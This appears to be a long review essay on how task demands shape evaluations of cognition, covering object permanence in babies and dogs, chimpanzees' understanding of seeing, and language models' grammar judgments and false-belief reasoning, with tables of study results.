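The difference is 2(P − S). It is positive if babies are surprised by the impossible (P is above zero and S is zero), but also if they prefer the swing they know (P is zero and S is negative). The original comparison of the two events can't separate these explanations.

A different first event can separate surprise from a preference for the familiar. If babies first watch the screen stop at the box, the difference between the impossible and possible events becomes 2(P + S). Babies who are surprised should still look longer at the impossible event, while babies who prefer a familiar swing should now look longer at the possible one. Bogartz and colleagues tested 36 babies, using three different first events, and found that novelty and familiarity accounted for the looking times without any effect of impossibility. In a second experiment, with 52 babies, those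 who had seen the first event fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as expected if they were still taking that event in.

Familiarity with the full swing is a serious objection to the drawbridge experiment, but it does not obviously explain why moving the box aside removed the preference, since the full swing was just as familiar in that control. In another experiment, five-month-olds reacted appropriately to events involving a hidden object after a delay of three or four minutes, which is hard to explain as the effect of a lingering visual impression.

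A 1997 experiment also casts doubt on the explanation that younger babies know where the toy is but can't coordinate two actions. Yuko Munakata and colleagues trained seven-month-olds in the action they needed to retrieve a toy. The babies used it more when the toy was behind a transparent screen than when it was behind an opaque one, although the action was the same. Munakata suggested that object permanence develops gradually, and that a weak memory of a hidden object may affect where a baby looks before it is strong enough to make the baby reach. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the results. If it is right, the question of whether five-month-olds have object permanence may not have a yes-or-no answer.

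### Dogs and the moving container

A harder test of object permanence uses invisible displacement. An experimenter puts a toy in a small container, moves the container behind one of several screens, secretly leaves the toy there, and then shows the child that the container is empty. By about the age of two, children can work out that the toy must be behind that screen.

According to Voudouris and colleagues, early studies concluded that dogs lacked object permanence because they failed this test, later work showed that the container had distracted them, and other tests now suggest that dogs do have the ability. Lea and Osthaus report that the early studies actually credited dogs with passing, some of them at eight weeks old. Doubts came later, when Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues varied where the container ended up. The dogs' choices fell to chance if the container wasn't next to the correct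 hiding place or if the experimenter took it away. They had apparently been searching near the container, which happens to be a good strategy in the usual test, so at this point they seemed to be relying on a cue, much as Clever Hans did.

Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, then tested whether the container itself affected the dogs' performance. They used one in visible displacement, where the dog sees the object reach its hiding place and doesn't have to infer where it is. Dogs normally do well at this, but they searched less accurately when the experimenter used a container. Only two of the original 42 dogs passed the controls with sham baiting, in which an experimenter goes through the motions of hiding something without leaving it there.

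If a container puts dogs off even when they can see where the object went, their failure with a container in the harder test is weak evidence that they can't keep track of an unseen object. But this doesn't mean they can. Müller and colleagues showed that the test was bad, but a better one was still needed.

Researchers including the psychologist Thomas Zentall tested dogs by hiding food in one of two identical-looking boxes at opposite ends of a beam and then rotating the beam. A dog that guessed would be right half the time.

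| What happened after the food was hidden | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Beam turned halfway round | 34% |
| Beam turned a quarter of the way round | 82% |
| Beam turned a quarter of the way round, out of the dog's sight | 53% |
| Owner led the dog halfway round the beam | 81% |

After a half turn, the empty box stands where the full one was. The dogs did worse than chance because they tended to go to the old place, and this error is more informative than random choice would have been. After a quarter turn, neither box is in its old position, and dogs that had watched the turn did well. Dogs that hadn't watched were close to chance, so the dogs were not relying on the smell of the food or hints from the experimenter.

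A dog might still pass by keeping its eyes on the box it associates with food, without thinking about what is inside. To test this, the researchers added a delay during which they blocked the dog's view or turned off the lights. Some dogs did much worse, but others were unaffected, and their success is harder to explain by constant watching.

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Zentall and Pattison (2016) conclude that dogs do understand invisible displacement. They add that dogs, like babies, look longer when a screen seems to pass through an object behind it, and when an object seems to have changed colour or size while hidden. The objection Bogartz and colleagues made about babies can also be made to the screen result, unless the experiment separated out the effects of familiarity.

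Most researchers are more cautious, according to Lea and Osthaus. Nobody doubts that dogs keep searching for something they saw disappear, but researchers dispute whether dogs can work out where it went when they didn't see it move. In a 2001 comparison, children and dogs searched for a toy behind a series of screens. Children who had found nothing behind the earlier screens sped up on their way to the last one, as though they had realised the toy must be there, whereas dogs slowed down. Dogs certainly have some object permanence, but researchers have not established that they have the more advanced kind and that the container kept them from showing it.

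### What chimpanzees know about seeing

Researchers changed the situation more drastically with chimpanzees, from asking for food to competing for it. In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. In one test, one person had a blindfold over her eyes and the other had one over her mouth. In another, one person had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside hers. The chimpanzees begged from both people about equally often. They reliably chose correctly from the start only when one person faced them and the other had her back turned. They seemed not to understand that people see with their eyes.

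Brian Hare and colleagues suspected that the task was unnatural. Chimpanzees in the wild don't usually have to choose between strangers offering food, but they compete for food, and a low-ranking chimpanzee that goes for food in front of a high-ranking one will probably lose it. In 2000 Hare's team put pairs of chimpanzees, one dominant and one subordinate, on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinates went more often for the piece that only they could see.

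The subordinates might have been reacting to the dominant's first move, so the researchers gave them a small head start. They might also have liked eating beside a barrier, but the preference went away when the barrier was transparent. In a follow-up the next year, subordinates were more willing to approach hidden food if the dominant had not watched it being hidden, or if a dominant that had watched was replaced by one that hadn't. Povinelli's laboratory failed to reproduce the basic result in 2002, but Hare's former colleagues obtained it again in 2007 with the pieces of food further apart, which made the competition more genuine.

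Povinelli thought that even a reliable result would not settle the question. A subordinate could succeed without any idea that the dominant sees or knows anything, by following a behavioural rule such as "leave food alone if a dominant has been facing it with nothing in between". He and Jennifer Vonk pointed out in 2003 that a chimpanzee with an idea of seeing would need much the same rule to tell when another animal could see. Crediting it with the idea as well therefore does not change the predicted behaviour. Morgan's canon, the principle of not assuming a higher mental process where a lower one will do, would favour the rule.

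Michael Tomasello, Josep Call and Hare replied that Povinelli's explanation needs one rule for barriers, another for dominant chimpanzees that watched earlier, and another for dominants that were swapped. They added that the chimpanzees had little chance to learn any of these rules in such unfamiliar situations. The single assumption that chimpanzees know something about what others see explains all the results. This is a good reason to prefer that assumption, but it doesn't refute Povinelli, because a sufficiently general rule about lines of sight might explain them too.

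A better test would use something that an animal could know about only from its own experience. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes had proposed one in the 1990s, and Povinelli took up the idea. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look different from the outside, only one of which it can see through. Two people then put the goggles on, and the experimenter records which person the chimpanzee begs from. The chimpanzee has never watched anybody behave differently in the two pairs, so it couldn't have learned a rule about how their wearers act.

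In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported an eye-tracking test of whether apes understand seeing. Some apes had learned at close range that a barrier was opaque, and others that it was see-through, although it looked solid to both groups from a distance. All of them then watched a film in which an object was moved while a person was behind the barrier. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look towards the place where the person would wrongly expect to find the object, and the others did not. Both groups saw the person do the same things, so a rule about posture or line of sight can't explain the difference. A sceptic could still say that the apes had learned only that things behind an opaque barrier can't be acted on. But that explanation requires an ape to apply what it learned from its own blocked view to somebody else's, which is already a good part of understanding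 seeing.

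## Grammar in small and half-trained language models

Unlike an animal, a language model keeps nothing from a test unless somebody trains it further, so researchers can give it the same problem in two formats and attribute any difference in its scores to the format. Grammar suits this approach because a researcher can either ask the model which of two sentences is correct or compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

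### One sentence pair, tested both ways

Hu and Frank used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Most came from BLiMP, a public collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature.

When a researcher compares the log probabilities of "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", the first four words contribute the same amount to both totals, so the result depends only on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "chair" or "chairs" after them.

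To ask, the researcher shows the model both sentences, numbered, with the question "Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct in English?" Hu and Frank did not wait for a written reply. They compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token, then swapped the sentences and asked again, since a model may favour one digit regardless of the sentence beside it. With invented figures:

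| Order of the sentences | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence first | 0.40 | 0.30 | Right |
| Correct sentence second | 0.37 | 0.33 | Wrong |

This model gets one out of two, which is chance. Swapping the sentences moved its probabilities in the right direction, but not by enough to overcome its bias toward "1". A model with a strong bias of this kind will score 50% on any number of pairs, however much grammar it has learned.

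Hu and Levy had already compared the two methods on six models, using several wordings of the question. Their tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence and choosing between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Measuring probabilities nearly always gave a better score than asking the model. A model's answers agreed less with its probabilities as the question became less like plain next-word prediction. Models that could answer the grammar questions at all also did better when given both sentences than when given only one.

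### Why the gap should shrink

Hu and Levy's results don't show whether the test format matters more for weaker models. Hu and Frank expected it to, because extra demands that an older child manages easily can make a younger one fail. They tested four abilities, each in a harder and an easier format, in 13 base models from five families: Pythia (five sizes from 1 to 12 billion parameters), OLMo (1 and 7 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

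| Ability | Example | Harder format | Easier format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete a grid of digits by finding the pattern | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 in all, and the chair is $10 dearer. What is the price of the coat? | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of $1.50, which is correct, and $3, which is tempting |
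| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a short passage | Ask which word comes next, then measure the right word's probability | Measure the right word's probability straight after the passage |
| Grammar | "That chair" or "that chairs" | Ask which sentence is better | Compare the probabilities of the sentences |

For the two kinds of reasoning, the contrast is between producing an answer and choosing one. Babies of six to nine months will look at an object that somebody names, although they can't yet say the word. A model has no speech muscles to control, but choosing can still be less demanding, because the right answer only has to beat the other options on the list rather than everything the model might write. Whether choosing is easier depends on those options. Hu and Frank cite work by Peter West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them,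 possibly because the wrong options were unusually plausible.

To pass in the harder format, a model needs both the ability being tested and the skill to handle the format. Suppose a small model gives the correct sentence the higher probability in 80% of pairs, but can use this knowledge on only 10% of questions and guesses on the rest. It will score 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53% on the questions. If a larger model has the right probabilities in 85% of pairs and can handle 90% of questions, it will score 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5%. The gap between formats falls from 27 percentage points to 3.5, although the larger model's grammar is only slightly better.

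Percentage points are a poor measure of this gap, because a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve. Hu and Frank instead used log odds, the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a rise from 50% to 67% and a rise from 98% to 99% both roughly double them. The gap is the log odds in the easier format minus the log odds in the harder one. In the invented example, the gap falls from about 1.27 to 0.25. For word prediction, Hu and Frank subtracted one log probability from the other.

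### What Hu and Frank found

The gap tended to be smaller in larger models. To check whether this was more than chance, Hu and Frank tested whether the effect of the format depends on model size, which is called an interaction. They ran a similar test on ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B, with the amount of training in place of size. In the table, z and t measure the size of the interaction relative to its uncertainty, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no interaction.

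| Ability | Format and model size | Format and training time |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 | z = 2.64, p = 0.008 |
| Reflective reasoning | Not significant | Not tested |
| Word prediction | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 | t = 24.41, p < 0.0001 |
| Grammar | z = 2.00, p = 0.046 | Not tested |

The evidence is strongest for word prediction. Early in training, the probability OLMo gave the right word directly after the passage rose quickly and levelled off, while the probability it gave after a question kept rising for much longer. On the digit grids, the model also began to choose the right answer before it could write it. An evaluator who tested an early checkpoint only in the harder format would have concluded that both abilities began later than they did. The same concern applies to later studies that track other abilities during training, such as those using false-belief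 stories.

The evidence for grammar is weaker. Its p-value is just under the conventional 0.05 limit, and the gap hardly changed with size in Pythia or OLMo, whose models scored near chance at every size tested when asked. Mistral came in one size, so the trend within families comes from Gemma and Llama-2. Hu and Frank didn't test grammar at the training checkpoints, because even the fully trained OLMo 7B did badly when asked. The study therefore has no direct evidence about how the gap for grammar changes during training.

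Pythia was also an exception in both kinds of reasoning, where its gap stayed fairly flat as its models got larger. Hu and Frank suspect that it had too little training, since it learned from about 207 billion tokens while most of the others learned from at least 2 trillion. Testing this guess would require a Pythia model with more training.

Reflective reasoning is a more instructive exception. Larger models did not do better at it, because they strongly preferred the tempting answer. In problems like the one about the coat, small models gave slightly more probability to the correct answer, $1.50, than to the tempting one, $3, but they gave much more to odd answers that were neither. This counts as success in the easier format, but these models probably could not work out the price and happened to rank two unlikely answers in the right order. A format with fewer task demands can make a small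 model appear to have an ability it lacks, especially if the list of options is short.

Some of the test material was on the internet before the models' training ended. Hu and Frank are interested in the difference between the formats' scores rather than the scores themselves, and they don't expect this to affect one format more than the other. A natural objection is that memorising a passage makes its last word more probable without making a question any easier to understand.

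 A model that had memorised passages could therefore show a gap in word prediction that has little to do with understanding the question.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

Researchers had already been arguing about what a model's bad answers to grammar questions mean. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, all OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. They showed the models 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked ten times whether each was grammatically correct. The models were right 56% to 59% of the time. About three-quarters of their answers were "yes", so they did fairly well on the grammatical sentences and no better than chance on the ungrammatical ones.

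The models also gave inconsistent answers. When asked the same question ten times, they gave the less common answer 1.84 times on average. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences more consistently, were more accurate on the ungrammatical ones, and improved with repetition. Dentella and her co-authors concluded that the models lacked human-like language abilities.

The inconsistency is weaker evidence than it looks because these models pick their words partly at random. A model that always gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 would still answer "no" about twice in ten tries. The bias towards "yes" is more serious, because the evaluator can learn very little from a correct "yes".

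In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the relevant feature, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each. Davinci2 and davinci3 now had perfect or nearly perfect scores on seven of the eight features. The exception was centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. People had scored only 47.1% on those sentences. The differences in probability also predicted fairly well which sentences people would accept.

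The same team repeated the questions with the exact instructions people had received, which were to answer C for correct or N for not correct. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that the original negative results need strong qualification.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. They argued that if probability reflects grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as when Dentella's team had asked the models for judgments. They also found that Hu's team had marked the reply "I will be meeting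 with John and Karen C" as a correct use of the letter C. That marking is hard to defend, but it doesn't affect the comparison of probabilities.

More broadly, the critics argued that success on one task doesn't justify calling a model's grammar human-like, just as a clock that is right once may not be working. They said they had claimed only that these models could not judge sentences as people do, not that models learn no grammar.

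### Why a cut-off fails

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answered the argument about the cut-off. The probability of a sentence depends on its grammar, but also on how likely anybody is to express that message in the first place. If people make a grammatical error with some small probability ε, then approximately:

- log P(correct sentence) = log P(message)
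- log P(incorrect sentence) = log P(message) + log ε + a constant

In a well-matched pair, both sentences have the same message, so subtracting one log probability from the other leaves only the effect of the error. With unrelated sentences, the difference also reflects their messages. Suppose a common message has a log probability of −20, a rare one has −40, and an error lowers either by 7. The ungrammatical version of the common message then has −27, far above the grammatical version of the rare one. No cut-off could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in such a case, even if the model's grammar were perfect. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

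Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the correct sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. A correct sentence picked at random from the whole set outscored a randomly picked incorrect one at most 75% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for length and word frequency.

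So the lack of a cut-off is no evidence that a model lacks grammar. But it does leave a difference between models and people, who can recognise that a sentence is unlikely but correct, or likely but incorrect. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" as an example of a likely mistake, which people make because "cabinet" is next to the verb. A researcher can separate grammar from likelihood by constructing a matched pair, but that doesn't show that the model can separate them itself.

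The two sides' main results are compatible. Dentella's team showed that three models could not reliably judge sentences on request, but Hu's team showed that the probabilities assigned by two of those models were sensitive to most of the same grammatical features. Neither result establishes whether the models' grammar is human-like.

Dentella's team anticipated the objection that the models might not understand the question. They replied that if researchers can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody can ever refute the claim that models have human-like abilities. This is a good reason to state in advance which results would count against an ability. Comparing probabilities meets that standard, because a model fails if it gives the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

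Results from more recent models suggest that the difficulty with questions was temporary. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a study by Jang and colleagues that asked models to rate how natural sentences sounded. For three models that can follow instructions, the ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 to 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The correlation was only 0.39 for a fourth model, llava-1.5, apparently because it had not learned to follow such prompts. Yet its probabilities, adjusted for features such as length, agreed with people's ratings about as well as those of the other open models, at between 0.72 and 0.79, so judging llava-1.5 by its ratings alone would have badly underestimated it.

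### Nested clauses

In "The keys that the man holds are red", one clause sits inside another and each verb has to agree with its own noun. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences like this by comparing the probabilities they gave to the singular and plural verbs. The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb, "holds". The researchers then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", which put the singular noun between two plurals. All four models then got the inner verb right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The plural nouns seem to have made the models favour "hold".

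The comparison with people came from earlier work in Italian by Lakretz's group, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, and in the longer sentences they did only slightly better than chance on it (p = 0.028). That study's models, which had an older design, did worse than chance. The difference is real, but a small human advantage on one verb is limited evidence for general claims about how people and models handle nested clauses.

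According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no preparation. He therefore added a few example sentences to the models' prompts. Lappin reports that Lampinen used two versions of a model called Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost every type of sentence. Both improved further with eight examples.

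Lampinen and Lakretz tested different models, so comparing their studies can't show how much of the improvement came from the examples. But the same model improved further when it was given eight examples instead of two, so the examples do matter. They are more likely to have shown the models what kind of sentence to expect, as the training did for people, than to have taught them the grammar. Two sentences can't teach much about agreement to a system that hasn't already learned it.

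Lampinen tries to make a species-fair comparison, in which each kind of subject faces similar task demands even if the tasks look different. Hu and colleagues borrow his example that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Leivada and her co-authors also want a fair comparison, but to them this means giving people and models the same kind of task and marking it the same way. That may not be enough. With the nested clauses, for example, giving both groups the same sentence and no other help would still favour people if they had practice that the models didn't.

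A comparison with models can also be unfair to people. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's argument that models beat people on complicated sentences because the models have access to every earlier word, while people rely on limited memory. If the test is meant to measure grammar, memory is a task demand for the human participants, and researchers should let them reread the sentence.

Later studies have used deeper nesting, as in "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy". Hardt reports in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* that GPT-4 remained highly accurate on such sentences when given five examples. People often find these sentences nearly impossible to understand. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), people averaged no more than 41.7% on any of seven difficult sentence types.

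A model could still score well by guessing what is plausible. It can work out who chased whom in "The cat that the dog chased meowed" just from knowing about cats and dogs. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, controlled for this with sentences such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", which have the same structure but describe unlikely events. They tested versions of DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini that have since been superseded. When the models did not write out their reasoning, their accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausibility made little difference with one or two nested clauses, but from three onwards the models did better on the plausible sentences, and by six the average difference was more than 9 percentage points.

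The wording of the questions may explain some of the lost accuracy. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one question asks for the consequence of the dog's involvement, and the expected answer is "none". A person who understood the sentence might not give that answer. But the questions took the same form for plausible and implausible sentences, so their wording doesn't easily explain why the gap in accuracy between the two grew with depth. The models probably relied more on plausibility as the structure became harder to follow. It is unclear whether people do the same, because the human comparison had only 24 participants, who each read one sentence with at most four nested clauses.

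## False-belief stories given to models during training

A language model learns grammar early in training, and learns much later to keep track of what a character in a story believes. To follow this later ability during training, researchers have used stories modelled on an experiment that psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In one of the original stories, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The child hearing the story then has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

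The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move. Wimmer and Perner told two such stories to children aged three to nine. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. When children in the middle group answered wrongly, they had forgotten where the chocolate started only about 20% of the time, so forgetting doesn't explain most of their errors.

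The test works only if Maxi's belief is false. If the chocolate had not been moved, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without considering Maxi. Psychologists call the broader ability to reason about what others believe, want and know "theory of mind", and many have treated this false-belief test as its standard measure.

### Doubts about the test in children

In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) argued that passing the task takes more than theory of mind. The child must follow two characters, remember two places and realise that the question is where the mistaken character will look, not where he should look. Three-year-olds also fail a version that involves no beliefs, in which somebody photographs a scene, changes it and asks what the photograph shows. Perhaps they fail both because they find it hard to set aside what is true now.

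Bloom and German's other reason was that children understand a good deal about minds before they can pass the test. Two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had not seen it put there. Bloom and German concluded that failing the test may reveal little about a child's understanding, but passing it is informative.

Even passing a false-belief test may be less informative than researchers thought. Medical Xpress (2021) describes an experiment in which William Fabricius's team added a third box, always empty, to the story where Maxi doesn't see his chocolate moved from one box to another. Young children chose the box where Maxi had left the chocolate half the time and the third box the other half. They seem to have reasoned that Maxi would look in the wrong place because he hadn't seen the move. With only two boxes, that reasoning always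 gives the right answer, because the only wrong place is the box where Maxi left the chocolate.

### The first models to pass

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the study's purpose wrote new stories for the tasks, because the classic ones were probably in the models' training data. A 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of the tasks and a January 2022 version solved 70%, which Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds.

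After reviewers asked for changes, Kosinski (2023) revised *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, adding three control stories to each task in which the character knows the truth, for instance because a cousin has told her. He also added a version of every story with the objects or places swapped and asked two questions about each version, so solving one task took 16 correct answers. The score of GPT-3's November 2022 version fell from 90% to 60% when he revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%.

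The controls show that much of the older model's success had not depended on what the character knew. But the scoring was very strict. A model that had a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would get all 16 right in only about 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶). Kosinski notes that studies of people usually score less strictly, so comparing these percentages with children's pass rates probably understates what the models could do.

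### The transparent bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) alters two of Kosinski's original stories in ways that should change the answer. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe it was full of chocolate. Ullman then made the bag out of clear plastic, and the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. In other versions, it gave 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

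The model's answers also depended on how the story ended. When the clear-bag story ended with "She loves eating" instead of a statement about what Sam believed, the model preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. An accidental double space in the prompt reversed that preference.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers. Kosinski replied that a few examples can't show how often a model fails, and that the model might have failed because it didn't understand transparency. Similarly, children from poor families once failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was.

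Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested that explanation in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by adding a few words at a time to stories about a transparent container.

| What the added words say | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
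| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, but saying that the character recognised the contents made a large difference. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, read this as evidence that many of the errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. This seems too generous to the model. People who look at something usually come to know about it, and the chimpanzee experiments on seeing tried to test whether apes grasp much the same connection. If the story states what the character recognises, the model doesn't have to infer it from what the character sees.

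Ullman later co-wrote a more measured assessment, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). The three researchers accept that altered stories may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind. They trace much of the disagreement to a confusion between giving the same answers as people and reaching them in the same way. For example, the mirror test checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself.

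### A balanced set of stories

The early studies relied heavily on OpenAI's models, whose training text and checkpoints outsiders couldn't examine. The 2026 studies use open models, together with stories that Sean Trott and others wrote for a 2023 experiment. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes back and wants the wine.

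Trott's team varied four features of each story:

- David is either away when Marta moves the wine or watching her do it.
- The last sentence begins either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".
- Either the garage or the fridge comes up first.
- Either the garage or the fridge is the last place mentioned before the final sentence.

With two options for each feature, every story has 16 versions, and 12 stories make 192. Researchers compare the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. The last two features prevent a model from doing well by always naming the place mentioned first or last. The other two rule out further shortcuts:

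| How a model might answer | David away, "thinks" | David away, "goes to get" | David watching, "thinks" | David watching, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name where the wine is now | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Name where the wine was at first | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Name the wrong place whenever the sentence says "thinks" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Go by what David saw | Right | Right | Right | Right |

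Each of the first three methods scores exactly half overall. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 613 people each completed one story and were right about 83% of the time. The best of the 41 open models tested scored 74.5%, roughly the same as GPT-3 in the 2023 study, and the average was 56.4%. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points.

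These models are fairly small by current standards, so their scores don't show what the strongest systems can do. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, GPT-4 had already done at least as well as people on false-belief tests, although it may have been trained on some of the test material.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the 192 stories to 17 models and found that larger models did better when the character was away but worse when the character had watched. Young children find false beliefs harder than true ones, but adults, like the larger models, do slightly worse on the true-belief versions. The table gives the share of correct answers for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, with each figure based on 48 stories.

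| Version of the story | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character away, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Character away, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Character watching, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Character watching, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The 13-billion model usually predicted a false belief even when the character had watched the move (third row). An evaluator who used only the top row would miss this and credit the model with near-perfect understanding of false beliefs.

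### What the word "thinks" does

The table shows that in the three larger models, "thinks" improves the answers when the character is wrong and worsens them when the character is right. In both cases, the word pushes the model towards the object's old location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from ordinary English. People who know that Bo went to the store tend to say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". If they say "Alex thinks" instead, a listener may suspect that Bo didn't go.

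If so, the models have learned something true about the word "thinks". When Trott and colleagues went back to the human answers from 2023, they found that people also named the original place more often after "thinks". The effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. However, what the character had seen affected people's answers much more than any model's. So the influence of "thinks" is human-like, but in several of these models it can outweigh the rest of the story.

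Kouwenhoven's team tested whether the word "thinks" was driving the answers by steering one model, OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which means altering its internal activity. They took pairs of stories that differed only in the wording of the last sentence, recorded the activity at the final token, and subtracted the activity for "goes to get" from the activity for "thinks". The result was a vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction in the model's activity. They could add it to the activity for another story to imitate "thinks", or subtract it to do the opposite. They built the vector from 11 of the stories and tested it on the twelfth, so that it couldn't carry information about the story it was tested on.

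In the middle layers of the model, the results were mostly as expected. Adding the vector to "goes to get" stories raised accuracy when the character had been away and lowered it when the character had watched. Subtracting it from "thinks" stories had the reverse effects. But adding it to "thinks" stories with an absent character, where the model was already doing very well, made the answers worse.

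The experiment shows that this direction affects the answers rather than just correlating with them. What the direction represents is less clear. "Thinks" and "goes to get" differ in several ways, including that one describes a state of mind and the other an action, and the team tried no other verbs. A model could also respond to "thinks" while keeping some track of what the character knows.

Further training changed the pattern but did not remove it. Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions improved answers to the "goes to get" stories about false beliefs, while training for step-by-step reasoning made them worse. This comparison puts the reasoning models at a disadvantage, because the researchers measured the probabilities at the end of the story without letting the models write out their reasoning first.

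### How the ability forms

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia on the same stories. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed near chance on the test as a whole, even at 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens, also stayed near chance. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in pretraining.

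A model appears to need both enough parameters and enough training text. Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in their training data and design, so comparing them can't establish that Pythia did worse only because it was trained on less text. The improvement within a single OLMo 2 model as it trained on more text is better evidence that the amount of text matters.

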